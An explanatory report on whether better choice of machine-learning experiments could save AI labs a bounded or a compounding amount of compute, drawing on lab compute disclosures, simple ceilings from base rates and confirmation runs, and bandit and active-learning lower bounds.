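# Does choosing machine-learning experiments better save a bounded or a compounding amount of compute?

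## What experiment selection is and what is in dispute

AI developers improve their systems largely by trial and error. A researcher thinks of a change, such as a new training method or a cleaner dataset, trains one model with the change and one without it, and compares the results. Every comparison uses computing power (compute), and most changes don't help. Experiment selection means deciding which experiments to run, in what order, and when to stop them. Researchers have long done this by judgement. If AI systems did it much better, a developer could learn more from the same amount of compute. People who forecast AI progress disagree about how much more, and about whether the gain would come once or keep growing.

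In this report, an experiment is a training or evaluation run done to learn whether an idea improves AI systems. An insight is an idea whose improvement holds up against a well-tuned baseline. This excludes the many changes that look good only against a poorly tuned baseline.

### The research loop

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives an unusually full account of this work on one of the company's own projects. Hugging Face, which hosts and builds open AI models, was training SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 11 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. The team started from a baseline design that others had already shown to work, then tested proposed changes one at a time in small runs, which practitioners call ablations. They kept a change if it improved the abilities they cared about, or if it brought some other benefit,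 such as lower memory use, without doing unacceptable harm. Each change they kept became part of a new baseline, against which they tested the next one.

The small runs are far smaller than the final run. Hugging Face's standard test trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens. This took about a day and a half on eight Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 300 chip-hours, about a thousandth of what the final run used. The developers of Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, ran some of their tests on a 3-billion-parameter model.

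In Hugging Face's experience, a change that hurts a small model can safely be discarded, but one that helps needs a longer test on a model closer to the final one before anybody relies on it. This second test takes far more compute than the first, so the loop consists of many small tests followed by a few large ones. Better selection could save compute at either stage, by skipping small tests of hopeless ideas or large tests of ideas whose early results were misleading.

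Other practitioners trust small tests less. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, interviewed five researchers for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). One of them pointed out that some techniques fail on small models but work on large ones. Training on human ratings of a model's answers may do nothing for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, but works on the much larger GPT-3. If this is common, small tests will miss some useful techniques, and there is a limit to how much compute a lab can save by shrinking its experiments.

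Ablations took about a quarter of the total compute in the SmolLM3 project, which began with a working recipe from an earlier model. The team ran over 100 ablations, which used 115,200 chip-hours. A restart and some debugging used another 46,080, and the final run used 276,480.

At companies nearer the frontier, the final training run accounts for a much smaller share of compute spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated its share of research and development compute at 9.6% for OpenAI, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The OpenAI figure relies on an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, that the company spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Epoch AI based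 that estimate on press reports of documents OpenAI had shown to investors. For 2025, it gives a projected figure of about $9 billion.

The remaining 77 to 90% covers generating synthetic training data and training models that the companies never released, as well as experiments. Denain and Wu add that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments account for a smaller share of the calculations performed than of the money spent. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, but Anthropic does not disclose how much of that was research. Experiments clearly take a large share of compute at the leading companies, though outsiders cannot tell how large.

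### Three factors in research output

The output of a research programme depends on how many experiments it runs, how much it learns from each, and how well it chooses them. Suppose a lab is looking for a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Faster code lets the lab run more experiments on the same chips. The lab learns more from each experiment if it tests each candidate at several model sizes and fits a trend to predict how it will perform at a larger size. It chooses experiments better if it notices that a proposed optimiser shares a flaw with several that have already failed, and tests something else.

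A researcher can choose better experiments by proposing good ones more often or by judging proposals more accurately. A program that ranks other people's ideas has only the second skill. Researchers use "research taste" to mean skill at choosing directions and experiments and at learning from the results. Taste comes mostly from experience in a particular field, and it can go out of date as the field changes. Careful reasoning supplements it, since a researcher who thinks through an experiment's likely outcomes may find that it is not worth running, or that one that uses less compute would answer the same question.

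The three factors are easy to confuse, partly because machine-learning researchers use the term "sample efficiency" both for learning more from each result and for picking more informative things to try. The confusion matters when judging evidence of a speedup. For instance, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that a lab whose algorithms become twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This feedback loop is real and may be important, but it works through the number of experiments, so it would operate just as well in a lab that chose its experiments at random.

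Removing subtle bugs overlaps only partly with experiment selection. One researcher Forethought interviewed expected a significant gain if no experiment ever had such bugs, and counted asking a misguided question as a bug. Asking a misguided question is a failure of selection, but a coding error spoils the information from a run that may have been well chosen. Stopping a run early is also part of selection, because the lab decides from partial results that the rest is not worth running.

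### Bounded and compounding savings

A saving here means a reduction in the number of experiments needed per insight. It is bounded if it has a finite limit, even a very large one, and compounding if it keeps growing because each round of progress improves how experiments are selected in the next.

Two hypothetical labs each need 100 experiments to find one insight and can run 1,000 experiments per model generation. Lab A adopts a new method that makes it ten times better at choosing experiments, then improves no further. Lab B uses each model it builds to help choose the experiments for the next, and the number of experiments it needs per insight halves with each generation.

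| Generation | Lab A: experiments per insight | Lab A: insights found | Lab B: experiments per insight | Lab B: insights found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 25 | 40 |
| 3 | 10 | 100 | 12.5 | 80 |
| 4 | 10 | 100 | 6.25 | 160 |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 3.1 | 320 |

Lab A finds more insights in each of the first three generations, and its running total stays ahead until the fifth. An observer comparing the labs during the second generation would conclude that Lab A had found the more important improvement, and for some purposes that would be right.

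Lab B's savings cannot compound forever. If every insight needs at least one test and one idea in a hundred is good, selection can cut the number of experiments per insight by a factor of 100 at most. Lab B would pass that limit by the seventh generation, when it would need less than one experiment per insight. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* points out more generally that accelerating growth is only ever one stretch of an S-shaped curve. A saving can therefore compound for a while and still be bounded. The practical question is how long the compounding lasts and how much progress happens before it stops.

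The size of a saving and whether it compounds are separate questions, though writers often conflate them. A lab might cut the number of experiments it needs per insight a thousandfold in one step and never improve again, so its saving would be large but bounded. Another lab's saving might compound, but at only 2% per generation, so it would take about 114 generations to reach even a tenfold saving. Evidence that selection can save "orders of magnitude" therefore doesn't show that the saving compounds, and a proof that the saving has a ceiling doesn't show that it is small.

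Good ideas may also become rarer as a field uses up the easy ones. If so, a lab would have to keep getting better at choosing experiments just to keep the number it needs per insight from rising. If the share of good ideas halved with each generation while the quality of Lab B's selection doubled, Lab B would still need the same number of experiments per insight. Its saving relative to unaided choice would compound, even though its progress would look steady from outside.

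### The two positions

Sceptics argue that machine learning is empirical. In Forethought's summary of their case, which it goes on to dispute, nobody can work out from first principles which changes will help, so labs have to run experiments, which take compute. On this view, a lab can make better use of that compute, but only up to a point. Past that point, extra intelligence helps little, and progress on a fixed stock of chips slows down because ideas get harder to find.

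People who train models say much the same. Hugging Face calls machine learning "very much an experimental science" and gives an example where intuition fails. Adding scientific papers to the training text does not reliably produce a better model and can make a small one worse, even though they sound like ideal material. Most of the researchers Forethought interviewed named the running time of experiments as the main constraint on faster progress, and one said that a backlog of jobs was already waiting for compute. One also argued that many people are already good at choosing experiments, that past experiments give limited guidance about future ones, and that noise in the data limits how good anyone can get at choosing. The noise argument applies however skilled the chooser is, because anyone who studies past results learns less from them when chance differences between runs are as large as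 the improvement being tested.

Some who expect very fast progress concede part of this. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks limited compute for experiments is the most important bottleneck to automated AI research, but that automated researchers could find ways around it, according to *Situational Awareness Summarized*, a digest of his 2024 essay series.

On the optimistic view, much smarter researchers would need far fewer experiments because they would start with better ideas, design runs that answer more questions, abandon failures sooner and get more out of small models. Forethought treats differences among people as a hint of what is possible. It cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one rather than its median one. The median answer was six times. The sample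 is small, and the guesses cover all research skills, not just choosing experiments. Still, if the gap between ordinary and excellent researchers is anywhere near that wide, it would be surprising if the best human were exactly at the limit of what is possible.

Another researcher in the Forethought interviews suggested that the value of experiments follows a power law, with a few worth vastly more than the rest. If so, a selector who could find those few would save nearly all the compute a lab now uses on the others. A sceptic can fairly reply that a power law doesn't imply that anyone can identify the valuable experiments before running them. Most of the disagreement seems to me to be about whether this is possible.

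In the interviews, the five researchers also imagined a company in which 30 AI copies replaced each employee, every copy thinking 30 times as fast as a person, for a 900-fold increase in thinking. They guessed that AI progress would run between 2 and 20 times faster, and stressed how unsure they were. Forethought found them through its professional contacts, in March 2024, and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress. Their guesses are limited evidence on the dispute because the copies had the same skills as the people they replaced. The guesses don't cover what researchers with much better judgement could do, or whether that judgement would improve with each model they built.

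Both sides agree that experiment selection can improve and that the improvement has a limit. They disagree about how far away that limit is, and about whether better AI systems would automatically be better at judging untested ideas or would first have to learn this from more experiments.

The answer matters for forecasts of software-only acceleration, in which better algorithms and data speed up AI progress while the amount of computing hardware stays fixed. A bounded saving would boost this acceleration only once, though possibly by a lot, while a compounding saving could help sustain it as long as selection kept improving faster than good ideas became scarce.

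## How much compute perfect selection could save

Two numbers each set a ceiling on the compute that any predictor can save. A predictor is a person, program or model that ranks ideas before anyone tests them. The first number is the base rate, p, the share of candidate ideas that would prove to be insights if a lab tested them all. The second is c, the share of research compute used for confirmation runs, the larger or repeated runs that check a promising idea before the lab adopts it.

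### The ceiling from the base rate

Suppose a lab picks ideas at random and tests them one at a time. Let p be the fraction of ideas that are good, and let N be the average number of tests the lab needs to find an insight. The lab always runs a first test, which fails with probability 1 − p and leaves the lab where it started, so N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. If 5% of ideas are good, the lab needs 20 tests per insight on average. With a perfect predictor, it would pick a good idea every time and need only one. Better selection can therefore save at most a factor of 1/p, or 20 in this case.

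The derivation assumes that every test uses the same amount of compute, gives the correct result and covers a single idea, and that the lab tests every idea it adopts. A lab could break the last two assumptions by trying five changes in one run, or by trusting its predictor enough to put untested changes into its next model. But if the model with five changes came out worse, the lab would need more runs to find out which changes were responsible, and if it skipped the tests, it wouldn't know which changes helped and which hurt.

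Random testing is also a weak baseline, because researchers already throw out ideas that look hopeless. The ideas they test should therefore succeed more often than p. If one in four of a lab's tested ideas works, perfect selection would save the lab a further factor of four in compute, however rare good ideas are in the wider pool.

### A screen that makes mistakes

Real predictors let some bad ideas through and reject some good ones. An example is a screen that passes 80% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones, applied to 1,000 ideas, of which 50 are good.

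| | Good ideas | Bad ideas | Total | Tests per insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ideas | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Passed | 40 | 95 | 135 | 3.4 |
| Rejected | 10 | 855 | 865 | 86.5 |

The lab tests 135 ideas and finds 40 insights, so it needs about 3.4 tests per insight, which reduces testing by a factor of about 5.9. It also rejects a fifth of the good ideas. That matters little if new ideas are easy to generate, since the lab needs only 25 ideas per insight instead of 20. If ideas are scarce, the lab may have to go back to the rejects, where each insight takes an average of 86.5 tests. A lab that eventually tests all 1,000 ideas saves nothing, although it finds most of its insights sooner.

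In general, if a screen passes a share s of good ideas and a share f of bad ones, the saving is 1 / (p + (1 − p) × f/s). When good ideas are rare, most of the remaining compute goes to testing bad ideas that pass the screen. If the screen in the example caught every good idea, the saving would rise only from 5.9 to 6.9, because the lab would still test the same 95 bad ones. Halving the number of bad ideas that pass would instead raise the saving to 9.1.

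### The ceiling from confirmation runs

Choosing better among untested ideas doesn't reduce the compute a lab needs to confirm the promising ones. Suppose confirmation takes up a fraction c of the lab's research compute, and exploration takes up the rest. If better selection cuts exploratory runs by a factor of k, the lab needs (1 − c)/k + c of its former research compute to get the same number of insights. Total compute therefore falls by a factor of 1 / ((1 − c)/k + c), which cannot exceed 1/c however large k becomes. This is the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up.

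If confirmation takes 40% of research compute, the screen above cuts the other 60% to about 10%. The lab then needs about half its former compute, a total saving of about 2.0. A perfect predictor would raise this only to 2.3, and even a lab that needed no exploratory runs at all would save no more than a factor of 2.5. The total depends heavily on c:

| Share going to confirmation (c) | Total saving with the screen | Total saving with a perfect predictor | Ceiling (1/c) |
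|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 20% | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 40% | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Replacing the screen with a perfect predictor would save the lab much more compute at 10%, but at 60% the savings would hardly justify the effort.

The second ceiling can also make a compounding saving look like a one-off saving. Suppose selection gets twice as good with each generation of models, as it does at the hypothetical Lab B, and that p is 5% and c is 40%. Tests per insight fall from 20 to 10, 5, 2.5 and then 1.25. The next halving would take them below one, which the first ceiling rules out. Total compute per insight falls by a factor of 1.43 in the first generation, then by 1.27, 1.16 and 1.09. The lab gains less each time, even though the predictor improves at a steady rate. An outsider who saw only the lab's total compute would probably conclude that it had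 made a one-off saving of a little over a factor of two.

### How the ceilings move

A lab can change both p and c. Suppose it has been testing only safe tweaks, of which one in five works, and starts to consider bolder ideas as well, so that p falls to 1%. The most that selection could save rises from a factor of 5 to a factor of 100, because random testing now needs 100 tests per insight on average instead of 5, while a perfect predictor still needs one. The lab benefits from the change only if the bolder ideas are worth more when they work, or if it was running out of safe ones.

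An ordinary predictor would also achieve little of the extra saving that is possible when good ideas are rarer. The screen in the example passes good ideas eight times as often as bad ones, so its saving cannot exceed a factor of eight, however rare good ideas become. At p = 1%, the lab would still need about 13 tests per insight after screening. To benefit from a pool of bolder ideas, it would need a predictor that rejects bad ideas much more reliably.

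Counting insights also treats them all as equally valuable, which understates how much good selection can save. Suppose a lab has 200 ideas, of which nine would each improve efficiency by 1% and one by 20%. A random test gains 0.145% on average. Testing the best idea first would gain 20%, about 138 times as much, whereas counting successes puts the maximum advantage at 20 times. The advantage shrinks as the lab works through the list, and falls to 20 times once it has found all ten insights. Ranking ideas by value therefore helps most when a lab has many more ideas than it can test.

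Labs may already be capturing some of that value. One researcher interviewed by Forethought thought that better coordination inside companies could bring large gains, but suspected that most progress comes from exceptional experiments that companies run anyway. If that is right, better selection would add less than the spread in the value of experiments suggests.

The second ceiling rises when confirmation takes less compute. If the lab in the example halved the compute for its confirmation runs, it would use 60 units on exploration and 20 on confirmation, instead of 60 and 40. Then c would be 25% and the ceiling would be 4. One way to do this, which came up in the Forethought interviews, is to choose the scale of each experiment to get as much information as possible from the smallest possible run. Techniques that work only on large models would still need large runs.

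Some confirmation runs also fail, and a good enough predictor would let the lab skip those too. If half of the 40% went to ideas that didn't hold up, only 20% would be unavoidable, and the ceiling would be 5. Strictly, then, the c in 1/c should count only the compute used to confirm ideas that turn out to be right.

Faster coding could lower c too. Researchers told Forethought that coding time usually limits small experiments more than compute does. If AI systems wrote that code quickly, labs would probably run many more small experiments. Exploration would then take a larger share of compute, and selection could save more of it.

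### How companies divide their compute

The best public evidence starts with Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on compute for training and $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models for users). It also booked $1 billion for research, a cost it spreads over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts actual research spending at $2 billion, and added this to the training figure because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates the two.

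OpenAI's "training" evidently covers much more than final training runs, which Denain and Wu estimate at only about $500 million of the combined $5 billion. The $500 million figure is rough. For GPT-4.5, for example, Epoch AI assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 chips ran for 90 to 165 days, a more than fourfold range in chip-days.

More recent figures mostly separate research and development (R&D) from inference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's reported cloud compute spending at $16.3 billion in 2025, up from $6.8 billion in 2024. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to R&D, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so its R&D compute grew even as R&D's share of the total fell. For Anthropic, Epoch AI used press reports for 2025, and Tom's Hardware used the company's filing for the first half of 2026. The figures for MiniMax and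 Z.ai come from their listing documents.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share of the total | Final runs as a share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% | – |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | – |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion, including internal use | $2.4 billion for paying customers | at least 66% | – |
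| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 12.3% |

The final-run shares for MiniMax and Z.ai cover twelve months, but the spending figures beside them cover nine months for MiniMax and six for Z.ai. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on Hailuo, its family of video models. Without Hailuo, Denain and Wu get 12.2%, with a plausible range from 6.4% to 23.5%. They consider this estimate too low because they could not remove Hailuo's experiments from the R&D total.

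The shares give a loose upper limit on the savings. If OpenAI had spent its 2024 R&D budget only on the final runs, the total would have been about ten times smaller. The same calculation gives a factor of about 8 for Z.ai and 4.4 for MiniMax. Better selection would save these companies less than that, since they would still have to confirm their insights and generate training data. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face's small model, the project's compute would have fallen by a factor of only about 1.4 if the ablations had used no compute.

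Companies behind the frontier may offer a natural test of selection. They can learn which ideas work from publications, rumours and the behaviour of leading models, which gives them a good predictor for little compute. Denain and Wu reasoned that such companies should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax seems to fit, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude to train its own model. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, as its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion because the data cover only three companies and have wide error margins.

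We can't calculate c from these figures because the R&D totals don't separate exploratory runs from confirmation runs. Confirmation could have taken a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, which would let better selection save up to a factor of ten, or most of it, which would limit the saving to less than a factor of two. Derisking runs, which prepare for a final training run, are probably the closest match to confirmation runs, but Epoch AI has no separate figure for them.

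The companies' own disclosures don't yet help estimate c. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. The company's first figure, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), is that 6% of its AI R&D compute went to safety work during one week in July 2026. This figure divides compute by the purpose of the research, whereas c depends on the stage an idea has reached.

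In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a more detailed scheme, in which AI companies would publish audited breakdowns of their compute use, perhaps every two weeks. Their invented example puts 64% of compute under "capabilities R&D", which includes experiments, data generation and the training of more capable models, so the published breakdown wouldn't reveal c either. The companies' internal records might, because Dean and Larsen also want them to log the chip-hours, code and datasets of every R&D job. A company that also marked which jobs were confirmation runs could work out c by adding up the chip-hours of those runs.

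## What bandit lower bounds prove, and what they assume

The 1/p ceiling assumes that every test gives the correct answer, but training runs are noisy. Two runs of the same recipe can score differently because they start from different random numbers, so a useless change sometimes beats the baseline and a good one sometimes loses to it. A lab therefore needs several runs to judge one idea and must decide how to divide its runs among ideas.

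Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, a choice among options, or "arms", whose values the chooser can learn only by trying them. They have proved lower bounds for several versions of the problem, showing that under certain assumptions no method can succeed with fewer than a stated number of trials. If those assumptions hold, the bounds apply to a superhuman AI system as much as to a person, which makes them the best mathematical evidence the sceptics have.

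### Searching for a good coin

In a simple model, a bag holds an endless supply of coins. Each coin stands for an idea, each flip for an experiment, and heads means that the idea beat the baseline. A share p of the coins are good and land heads 60% of the time, while the rest land heads 50% of the time. A searcher may flip any coin as often as she likes and wants to pick a good one, with at most a δ chance of picking a bad one.

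Malloy, Tang and Nowak (2012), in *The Sample Complexity of Search over Multiple Populations*, proved a lower bound on the number of flips she needs. In the form that Jamieson, Haas and Recht (2016), in *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions*, give it, the expected number is at least a constant times the larger of

(1 − δ)/p and (1 − δ)/(p × KL).

The first expression is close to the 1/p of the noise-free case, and the second adds the effect of noise. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how clearly one flip separates a bad coin from a good one. Heads is 1.2 times as likely from a good coin as from a bad one (0.6/0.5), and tails is 1.25 times as likely from a bad coin as from a good one (0.5/0.4). A bad coin lands on each side equally often, so evidence that it is bad slowly accumulates. The average gain per flip on a logarithmic scale is the KL, which is ½ ln 1.25 − ½ ln 1.2,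 or about 0.0204.

If p is 2% and δ is 5%, the second expression comes to 0.95/(0.02 × 0.0204), or about 2,300 flips. Without noise, 50 flips would be enough on average. Doubling p to 4% halves the 2,300. Doubling the gap, so that good coins land heads 70% of the time, cuts it to a little under a quarter, because KL grows roughly with the square of the gap.

Jamieson and colleagues leave the constant in front unspecified, and their version applies only when p is small compared with δ. Malloy and colleagues also give a version with explicit constants and without that restriction. For these coins it gives about 2,270 flips, so the unspecified constant matters very little here.

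Jamieson and colleagues note that the bound covers every adaptive strategy, so a searcher can't escape it by dropping poor coins early or going back to earlier ones. Flips of one coin give no information about the next, so she has to use some flips to reject each bad coin, and the bag holds 49 bad coins for every good one. Going back to a coin doesn't help because it is exactly as promising as when she set it aside. Chandrasekaran and Karp (2012) proved in *Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips* that the optimal strategy is to flip, at every step, the coin that currently looks most likely to be good.

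A simple rule comes close to the limit. Suppose good coins land heads 55% of the time and bad ones 45%, which makes them about as hard to tell apart as before. Malloy and colleagues show that the searcher can flip each coin until either tails outnumber heads, when she discards it, or heads lead by a set number, when she accepts it. With p at 2% and a required lead of 35, she picks a bad coin about 4% of the time and needs about 2,860 flips on average. The lower bound for the same error rate is about 2,380, so even the most intelligent searcher could save at most 17% of the flips this rule needs.

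About 91% of those 2,860 flips go to coins she later discards, and the other 9% go to the coin she accepts. If that 9% counts as confirmation, the ceiling, 1/c, is about 11.

Stopping early saves many more flips than any refinement of the rule. A searcher who flips every coin the same number of times needs at least 12,800 flips at that error rate, more than four times as many. The SETI project already avoids this waste in its search for extraterrestrial signals. According to Malloy and colleagues, it tests a frequency up to five times but moves on at the first reading below a threshold. A lab that still runs every experiment to the end could make the same saving, but only once.

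The simple rule requires the searcher to know the two heads rates and the approximate value of p. Jamieson and colleagues designed methods that work without this knowledge and increase the number of flips needed by only logarithmic factors.

A bag with two types of coin is also an unusually hard case. *Pure-Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits with General Arm Reservoirs* (Aziz, Jamieson and Aslam, 2018) observes that it allows no gradual improvement, because the searcher either has found a good coin or has not. The paper proves upper and lower bounds that apply whatever the mix of values in the bag. In its formula for the number of trials, each bad coin contributes 1/gap², where the gap is its distance from the best, so near misses take many more trials to reject than hopeless ideas. Suppose 2% of ideas are good, 8% fall short by 0.1 and the other 90% fall short by 0.4. The formula then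 gives less than a sixth of the trials needed if every bad idea fell short by only 0.1.

The method Aziz and colleagues recommend uses this. It tries many arms once, drops the worst half, doubles the number of trials for each remaining arm, and repeats. They argue that this explains why the most aggressive setting of Hyperband, a program for tuning training settings, nearly always works best.

### Picking the best of a short list

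A lab often wants to find the best of a short list of candidates, which the bandit literature calls arms. The number of trials this takes depends on how close the other arms are to the best one. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) reviews many results that rest on one quantity, H, which is the sum of 1/gap² over all the arms. An arm's gap is how far it trails the best arm, and the best arm's gap is its lead over the runner-up.

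*Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) tightened these results. When the noise follows a bell curve with variance σ², the minimum number of trials is a value between 2σ²H and 4σ²H, multiplied by a factor that depends only on δ and is about 2.65 when δ is 5%. The paper also gives a strategy that matches this minimum in the limit as δ goes to zero.

Suppose a lab compares ten training recipes, scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, and the best recipe leads all the others by one point. H is 10, and the lab needs at least 53 runs. If one rival trails by only a tenth of a point, H rises to 208 and the minimum to about 1,100 runs. Nearly all the extra runs go to separating the top two recipes. No selection method can avoid them if the lab insists on identifying the best recipe, but the lab could accept either of the two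 and lose at most a tenth of a point.

Katz-Samuels and Jamieson (2019), in *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms*, worked out how much this tolerance saves. If m of n options are good enough, the number of trials needed to find one is proportional to n/m, but proving that the chosen option is near the best takes a number proportional to n, because any untried option might be far better. In a simulation based on votes for 9,061 entries in a *New Yorker* caption contest, their method settled on near-best captions several orders of magnitude sooner than a standard method did, for a wide range of tolerances. This is encouraging for AI research, where an insight has to beat a well-tuned baseline but needn't be the best idea available.

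The bounds change again when the lab fixes its compute budget in advance and wants the lowest chance of error. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016) proved in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* that, for any strategy, there is at least one problem with K arms where the chance of error after T trials falls no faster than exp(−T/(H log K)), apart from constants. Here H is the difficulty of the problem. Researchers had widely assumed that the chance of error could fall as fast as exp(−T/H). Reaching the reliability they expected therefore takes about log K times the budget, which is 2.3 times for ten arms and 6.9 times for a thousand. The lab needs this extra budget because it doesn't know H. If it knew an upper limit on H that was close to the true value, it could avoid the extra factor.

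### When one result tells you about others

All of these bounds assume that the result for one idea carries no information about any other. Chandrasekaran and Karp's proof of optimality relies on this assumption, since it treats each coin as a separate game. The assumption is often false for research ideas. For example, an optimiser that shares a flaw with several failed ones will probably fail too.

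Shared structure can reduce the number of tests by some factor, and it can also change how that number grows with the number of options. Suppose a lab wants to find the highest of 1,000 learning rates (the size of each adjustment during training) at which a model still trains stably. If training is stable up to some value and unstable above it, the lab can test the middle value and discard the half of the range that the result rules out. Ten tests are enough to find the value, and 20 would be enough for a million learning rates.

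The lab has to know that the values are ordered this way. If it only guesses that there is one threshold, and the guess is right, it will still find the threshold in ten tests. But to verify that every value below the threshold is stable and every value above it is unstable, it would have to test all 1,000. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson use a similar example to distinguish finding an answer from verifying it.

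Active learning is the study of this kind of saving. An active learner chooses which examples a person or an experiment will label, while a passive learner takes labelled examples at random. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses the noise-free threshold as its standard example. To reach an error rate of ε, a passive learner needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε, whereas binary search needs about log₂(1/ε). The saving is exponential because each label in binary search halves the remaining error.

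Noise doesn't always remove this advantage. If each test of a learning rate gave the right answer only 60% of the time, the lab could repeat each of the ten tests about 160 times and take the majority answer. It would need about 1,600 runs instead of ten, and would have roughly a 5% chance of getting at least one of the ten answers wrong. The number of runs would still grow very slowly with the size of the range.

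The exponential saving disappears when the labels near the boundary are close to coin tosses, or when no rule that the learner considers fits the data exactly. Let η be the error rate of the best available rule. Suppose the labels are almost random, with a slight lean one way, in a fraction 2η of cases, and clean in the rest. The best rule is wrong in about half of the almost random cases, so its error rate is about η. If a rule that gets the lean backwards has an error rate higher by ε, the lean is only about ε/(2η), and measuring it takes on the order of η²/ε² labels. Any learner needs this many labels, however intelligent it is, for the same reason that the coin bound holds.

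The table gives these orders of magnitude, leaving out constants, for a best available error rate of 10%.

| Extra error allowed (ε) | Random labels, no noise | Chosen labels, no noise | Labels needed because of the noise (η²/ε²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 1% | 100 | 7 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

Choosing which cases to label still helps when there is noise, but in this example the saving is a fixed factor instead of exponential. An active learner can label only the uncertain cases, while a passive learner comes across them at random, a fifth of the time when η is 10%. The active learner therefore needs about a fifth as many labels, however small ε becomes.

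The general results agree. The survey *Active Learning* (2020) reports that the A² algorithm works under any kind of noise with on the order of η²/ε² labels, and that Kääriäinen showed active learning typically brings no exponential improvement when no available rule fits the data. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) credits Kääriäinen, together with Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, with showing that under arbitrary noise an active learner cannot in general beat a passive one by more than a constant factor. Under milder noise conditions, it can do better.

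Noise also causes practical trouble, because one misleading label can make a search discard the region that contains the answer. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, point out that many earlier methods had problems with data that no rule fits perfectly. Their method weights each label to correct for how the learner chose it, and in their experiments it reduced the number of labels needed for good predictions.

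Accepting a higher error rate can restore much of the speed. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) studies rules that divide a space of d dimensions with a flat boundary. If the learner accepts an error rate that is some constant multiple of the best possible, the number of queries it needs grows in proportion to d and, apart from one term of at most order 1/ε, only with powers of log(1/ε).

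### Tuning many settings at once

A lab that tunes several settings together can usually assume that similar settings give similar results. Bayesian optimisation relies on this assumption to fit a smooth surface to the results so far, and uses the surface to choose the next experiment. *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher, 2017) proves a minimum number of noisy trials that any such method needs, and lists tuning machine-learning systems among the uses of Bayesian optimisation.

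Let d be the number of settings, σ the standard deviation of the noise, B a limit on how rough the surface can be, and ε the acceptable shortfall from the best result. For extremely smooth ("squared exponential") surfaces, the number of trials needed is at least of order (σ²/ε²) × (log(B/ε))^(d/2). For rougher "Matérn" surfaces with smoothness ν, it is at least of order (σ²/ε²) × (B/ε)^(d/ν).

The proof uses a surface that is almost flat except for one narrow bump, so trials away from the bump reveal hardly anything. Smoothness limits how narrow the bump can be. If its width is a tenth of each setting's range, it has 100 possible locations with two settings and ten billion with ten. The ten-setting case is close to the coin problem with a base rate of one in ten billion.

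The next table shows how much the lower bound rises when a lab halves the acceptable shortfall, starting from a B/ε of 100.

| Number of settings (d) | Extremely smooth surface | Matérn surface with ν = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 times | 7 times |
| 10 | 8 times | 64 times |
| 20 | 16 times | about 1,000 times |

Noise alone accounts for a factor of four in every row. The rest comes from the number of places where the best point could be. Smoothness removes most of this remainder when there are two settings, but far less when there are 20, unless the surface is extremely smooth.

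Later work has supported these bounds. *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) reports that known methods nearly match the bound for extremely smooth surfaces, and that researchers have narrowed the gap for Matérn surfaces. *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025) notes that mathematicians have rederived the Matérn bounds by a different method.

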